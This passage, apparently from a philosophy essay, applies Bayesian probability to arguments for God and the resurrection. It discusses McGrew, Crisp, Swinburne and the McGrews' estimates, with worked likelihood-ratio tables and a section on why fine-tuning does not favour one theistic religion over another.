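Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, gives an everyday example of evidence that supports a specific claim and a general one at once. She imagines that she has never heard of Croatia and opens an email from a man called Ante Tiric, who says he lives there and would like to discuss philosophy. Before she reads the email, "there are Croatians" is improbable for her, and "a Croatian called Ante Tiric will write to me" is even less probable. After she reads it, both are probable. She doesn't have to prove that Croatians exist before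 concluding that this one has written to her. The McGrews had earlier made the same point with an email from Plantinga, sent to someone who had never heard of him.

McGrew has no idea how likely Croatians are to write to her, but she doesn't need to know, because the likelihood ratio can be large even if both likelihoods are tiny. Suppose the probability of getting such an email is one in a billion if there are Croatians. If there are none, it is much lower, say one in a trillion, because even a spammer would probably name a real country. The email is then 1,000 times as probable if there are Croatians.

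McGrew calls the demand that people settle whether there is a God before they consider evidence that God did something in particular "separationism". The atheist philosopher J. L. Mackie held that reports of miracles can hardly ever be a worthwhile argument for someone who starts out as an atheist or agnostic. Edward Feser, a Catholic philosopher, similarly thinks that naturalists can dismiss evidence for the resurrection until other arguments have undermined their naturalism. Separationism is wrong as a general rule, because strong enough evidence can overcome any prior probability above zero.

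The email is a favourable example, however. Almost every email comes from somebody, and even someone bad at geography knows there are countries she hasn't heard of. Nobody has comparable experience of gods, and most believers reject many of the miracles that other religions report. The email is also stronger evidence that somebody wrote it than that the writer is a Croatian called Ante, because a fraudster could have invented the name and the nationality.

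### Two to one

In a 2009 essay that McGrew discusses, the philosopher Thomas Crisp accepts that an earlier probability doesn't generally limit a later one, but argues that it nearly does in the case of the resurrection. Minimal theism, his name for the claim that there is some god or other, tells us almost nothing about what the god would do, so it gives us little reason to expect the evidence for the resurrection. Crisp thinks the likelihood ratio for minimal theism is either unknowable or not much above 1, but to be generous he supposes that it is 2 to 1. If minimal theism starts at no more than 0.5, it rises to at most about 0.67, and the resurrection can't be more probable than that. His final estimate for theism on all the evidence is between 0.7 and 0.9.

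We can check the 2 to 1 by asking what it depends on. Let R be a specific claim about what God did, and suppose the evidence is S times as probable if R is true as it is if R is false, whether or not there is a God. Then

likelihood ratio for "God exists" = 1 + P(R | God exists) × (S − 1).

The ratio depends on how strong the evidence for R is and on how probable it was beforehand that God, if there is one, would do such a thing.

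Swinburne has suggested values for most of these quantities. Let R be the claim that God became incarnate in Jesus and raised him from the dead. He puts the probability of the historical evidence at about 0.1 if God became incarnate and 0.001 if not, so S is 100. He starts with a probability of 0.5 that God exists, although he thinks the general arguments for God justify a higher one.

| P(R given that God exists) | Likelihood ratio for God's existence | God exists, after the evidence | R, after the evidence |
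|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50.5 | 98% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 10.9 | 92% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.5% |

The first row matches the probability of about 0.97 that Swinburne reaches in *The Resurrection of God Incarnate* (2003), and the third matches Crisp's 2 to 1 and 0.67. Two people can agree about the strength of the historical evidence and still reach very different conclusions, because they disagree about what a God would be likely to do. Swinburne argues that a good God would have reason to become incarnate to atone for human wrongdoing, and to reveal this to us. His estimate, like the probability that a designer would want life, depends on the designer's aims.

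Crisp also doubts the 0.1 because God might prefer to stay partly hidden, and Crisp sees no principled way to say how much evidence such a God would leave. He thinks that, for all we know, the true ratio for the incarnation is closer to 2 to 1 or 5 to 1 than to 100 to 1.

McGrew answers that Crisp considers only one half of the fraction, the probability of the evidence if God exists. Without any god, dead people stay dead, and their friends don't usually report touching them and having long conversations with them. If the evidence is almost impossible without a god, the ratio can be enormous even though we can't say how probable the evidence is with one. The formula partly supports her. If S is a trillion, the ratio for God's existence is about a million even when P(R | God exists) is only one in a million. We don't have to know exactly how likely God was to raise Jesus, as long as the probability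 isn't so low that it cancels S. But nobody can calculate S from probability theory alone.

### Disputed history

Probability theory explains how to multiply the probabilities of Plantinga's six steps and why the result changes with new evidence, but it doesn't supply those probabilities. The steps about a revelation and God's endorsement of Jesus depend mainly on what God would want. Historians disagree about what Jesus taught, whether there is good evidence that he rose, and which church, if any, has kept to his teachings. Plantinga thinks that because the experts are so divided, we should probably say we don't know how probable the resurrection is.

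The McGrews think the historical evidence is overwhelming. They rely on the women who said that the tomb was empty and that they had seen Jesus, on thirteen men who were willing to die for saying they had seen him too, and on the conversion of Paul, who had persecuted Christians. They calculate that this evidence would raise a prior probability of 10^-40 for the resurrection to about 0.9999, which requires S to be about 10^44.

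A figure of this size is as vulnerable to small doubts as Barnes's figure for the constants. Suppose that, if there was no resurrection, there is a one-in-a-million probability that some shared cause would have produced all of this evidence anyway. The witnesses might have influenced one another, or the stories might have grown in the retelling. S then can't be more than about a million. That would still be very strong evidence, but it would raise a prior of 10^-40 only to about 10^-34. The McGrews know that independence matters, and in December 2025 they added a note to the chapter that refers readers to Lydia McGrew's newer work on it.

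Their calculation also assumes that the Gospels come from Jesus's disciples or from people who knew them, although they acknowledge that New Testament scholars disagree a great deal. In September 2025 they withdrew their endorsement of Gary Habermas's research on what scholars agree about. They had relied on it to say that even sceptical scholars widely accept that the disciples testified to the resurrection in the traditional way, but now doubt that most of them do. They still think the Gospels report what the disciples claimed, but argue for this from the texts themselves.

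Raphael Lataster's sceptical *The Case Against Theism* casts doubt on the historical sources before turning to probability, and treats even Jesus's existence as questionable, which few historians do. On the other side, *Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy?* (2025) models how the number of witnesses and the length of time they kept to their story bear on whether they were sincere. This helps to answer the suggestion that the disciples lied, but sincere people can be mistaken. In *Natural Theology's Case for Jesus's Resurrection*, Gauch (2011) notes that both Swinburne and the McGrews still need to clarify how strong their evidence is and how much their cases depend on general arguments for God.

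### What fine-tuning adds

The McGrews also explain how general evidence for God bears on Christianity. Their example is the argument that the first living cell was designed. If it works, it supports Christianity only by supporting God's existence, and someone who was already certain that God exists would learn nothing more about Christianity from it. Testimony about the resurrection works the other way round, supporting God's existence by supporting a specific claim about what God did. Fine-tuning is like the cell:

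P(Christianity | God exists and fine-tuning) = P(Christianity | God exists).

The same holds for any other religion according to which God set up the universe and wanted living creatures. Suppose that two such religions, A and B, can't both be true, and that fine-tuning is 50 times as probable if there is a God as it is if there isn't.

| Claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
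| Religion A is true | 6% | 28% |
| Religion B is true | 4% | 19% |
| God exists, but neither religion is true | 10% | 46% |
| There is no God | 80% | 7% |

Followers of A can correctly say that fine-tuning has made their religion more than four times as probable, but the same is true of B, so A is still one and a half times as probable as B. More evidence of this kind wouldn't change A's 30% share of the probability that God exists, just as fine-tuning didn't change God's share of the probability of a designer.

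Fine-tuning could favour one religion over another if they differed about whether God would want a universe like ours, or about whether God chose its constants. For example, a religion whose god shaped the world out of existing material gives less reason to expect fine-tuned constants. But Judaism, Christianity and Islam all teach that God created the world and meant it to contain living things, so it is hard to see how the constants could favour one of them over the others.

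If every cell contained the words "Made by Yahweh", McGrew's counterpart to the creed in the stars, that would be evidence for a particular God because the words include a name. Good evidence that God raised Jesus would also distinguish between the religions, since Judaism does not accept that God raised him and the usual Muslim view is that he did not die on the cross. In the earlier example, the testimony made God's existence much more probable but cut the probability of a God who did not raise Jesus from 19% to 2%. But other religions also report miracles, and Hume argued that equally credible reports from opposing religions cancel one another. Whether the reports are equally credible is a historical question that the constants of physics don't help answer.
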